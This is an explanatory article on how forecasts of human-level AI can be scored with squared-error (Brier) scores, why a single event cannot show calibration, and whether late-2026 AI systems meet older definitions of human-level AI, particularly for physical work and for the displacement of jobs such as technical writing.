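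Forecasters who are right about next year's benchmarks aren't necessarily right about human-level AI. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Half of them expected human-level AI, under ESPAI's strict definition, by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half was about as accurate on the survey's questions as the respondents who gave later dates.

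### What the end of 2028 could tell

The Center for the Governance of AI's ten-year question from 2018 is the first of the older human-level AI forecasts with a usable deadline. Its published median was a 54% chance by 2028. A common way to score such a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't, and a lower score is better. We can compare a forecast of 10%, roughly the chance that the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2022 gave for 2029, with one of 50%, the median among Americans who gave a forecast.

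| Chance given to human-level AI by the end of 2028 | Score if it hasn't arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The 10% forecast scores much better than the 54% forecast if human-level AI hasn't arrived, but the 54% forecast scores better by an even larger margin if it has. A 50% forecast scores the same either way, so a person who gave it can't do well or badly.

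Winning on this one event wouldn't prove that a forecast was the better one to make. Suppose the true chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 is q. A forecast of p then has an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Forecasts of 54% and 10% do equally well on average if the true probability, q, is 32%, halfway between them. The 54% forecast is better if q is higher than that, and the 10% forecast is better if q is lower. But we will see only whether human-level AI arrived, which won't settle which forecast was better, because it could arrive even if q was 15% or fail to arrive even if q was 60%.

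A group is well calibrated if things it calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and things it calls 54% likely happen just over half the time. Checking this takes many events. The probability that at least four of ten independent events happen is about 89% if each has a 54% chance, but only about 1% if each has a 10% chance. Ten results could therefore separate the two forecasts fairly well, but one could not. Having 2,000 respondents doesn't help, because they all forecast the same event.

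If 2026 ends without human-level AI, that can't refute the American public's forecast. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of its arrival by 2026, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

### Late-2026 systems and the older definitions

Somebody will also have to decide whether human-level AI exists. Walsh's definition covers most professions, and the Center's covers almost all economically relevant tasks.

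A high benchmark score doesn't show that AI can do a person's whole job, even when the work is done on a computer. METR's RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine learning problems, scored on a scale where 1 is the level human experts reached. By the end of 2025, the best AI result was 1.13, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI points out that these problems are much tidier than real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

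Such a result counts for more under the Center's definition than under Walsh's. The Center's definition compares machines with the median human, who knows no machine learning, so AI that beats experts on a task of this kind easily meets the standard for that task. Walsh's definition covers whole professions, so success on a few well-defined problems isn't enough to meet it.

Physical work is a clearer obstacle, because both definitions include it and all the AI results described above come from work on a computer. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, panelists agreed more about robotics than about any other limitation. One roboticist said sensors and communication delays would slow robots down "regardless of how good the brain is".

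Driving shows that a machine can do some of an occupation's work well and still be far from doing all of it. One LEAP panelist put Waymo's driverless taxi fleet at 1,500 cars in 2025. Others doubted that the company's success in Phoenix would carry over to New York or Boston, and pointed out that it had started in cities with little ice or snow.

This evidence is more than a year old, and robots may have improved since, but they would need enormous improvement to do almost all physical tasks better than the median human, as the Center's definition requires. Walsh's "most human professions" is a lower standard, but it still includes far more than desk work. Late-2026 systems therefore appear to fall short of both definitions, mainly because of physical work.

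### Being able to do a job and taking it away

Some of the experts' reasons for caution are already out of date. In 2018, Walsh wrote that computers could produce short news reports but had "a long way to go" before they could write long and detailed technical documents. He therefore sided with the experts on technical writers. Most of his news readers had considered that job at risk of automation, but only a minority of the experts had.

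Computers no longer have that far to go. LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, written in 2025 to describe very little further progress, still included AI that could write PhD-standard literature reviews. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to Todd, and each solution requires a detailed technical argument. On this ability, the readers' expectations have been nearer the truth than Walsh's.

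Whether technical writers will lose their jobs is a separate matter, and Walsh's question covered the period to about 2037. A company whose software drafts its manuals might dismiss its writers, or keep them to check the drafts and produce many more manuals. Walsh also cited an official US forecast that the number of technical writers would grow by 10% to 14% over the following decade.

LEAP's experts made the same distinction in 2025. They expected that by 2030 AI would solve three-quarters of FrontierMath's problems, but that the United States would still have 2% more white-collar jobs than at the start of 2025. The earlier trend implied growth of 6.8%.

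When employers hire fewer people, it is hard to show that AI is the reason. At 15 leading technology companies, people with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but about 7% by late 2025. Some of LEAP's panelists thought AI would help keep that share low, while others pointed to the wider economy.
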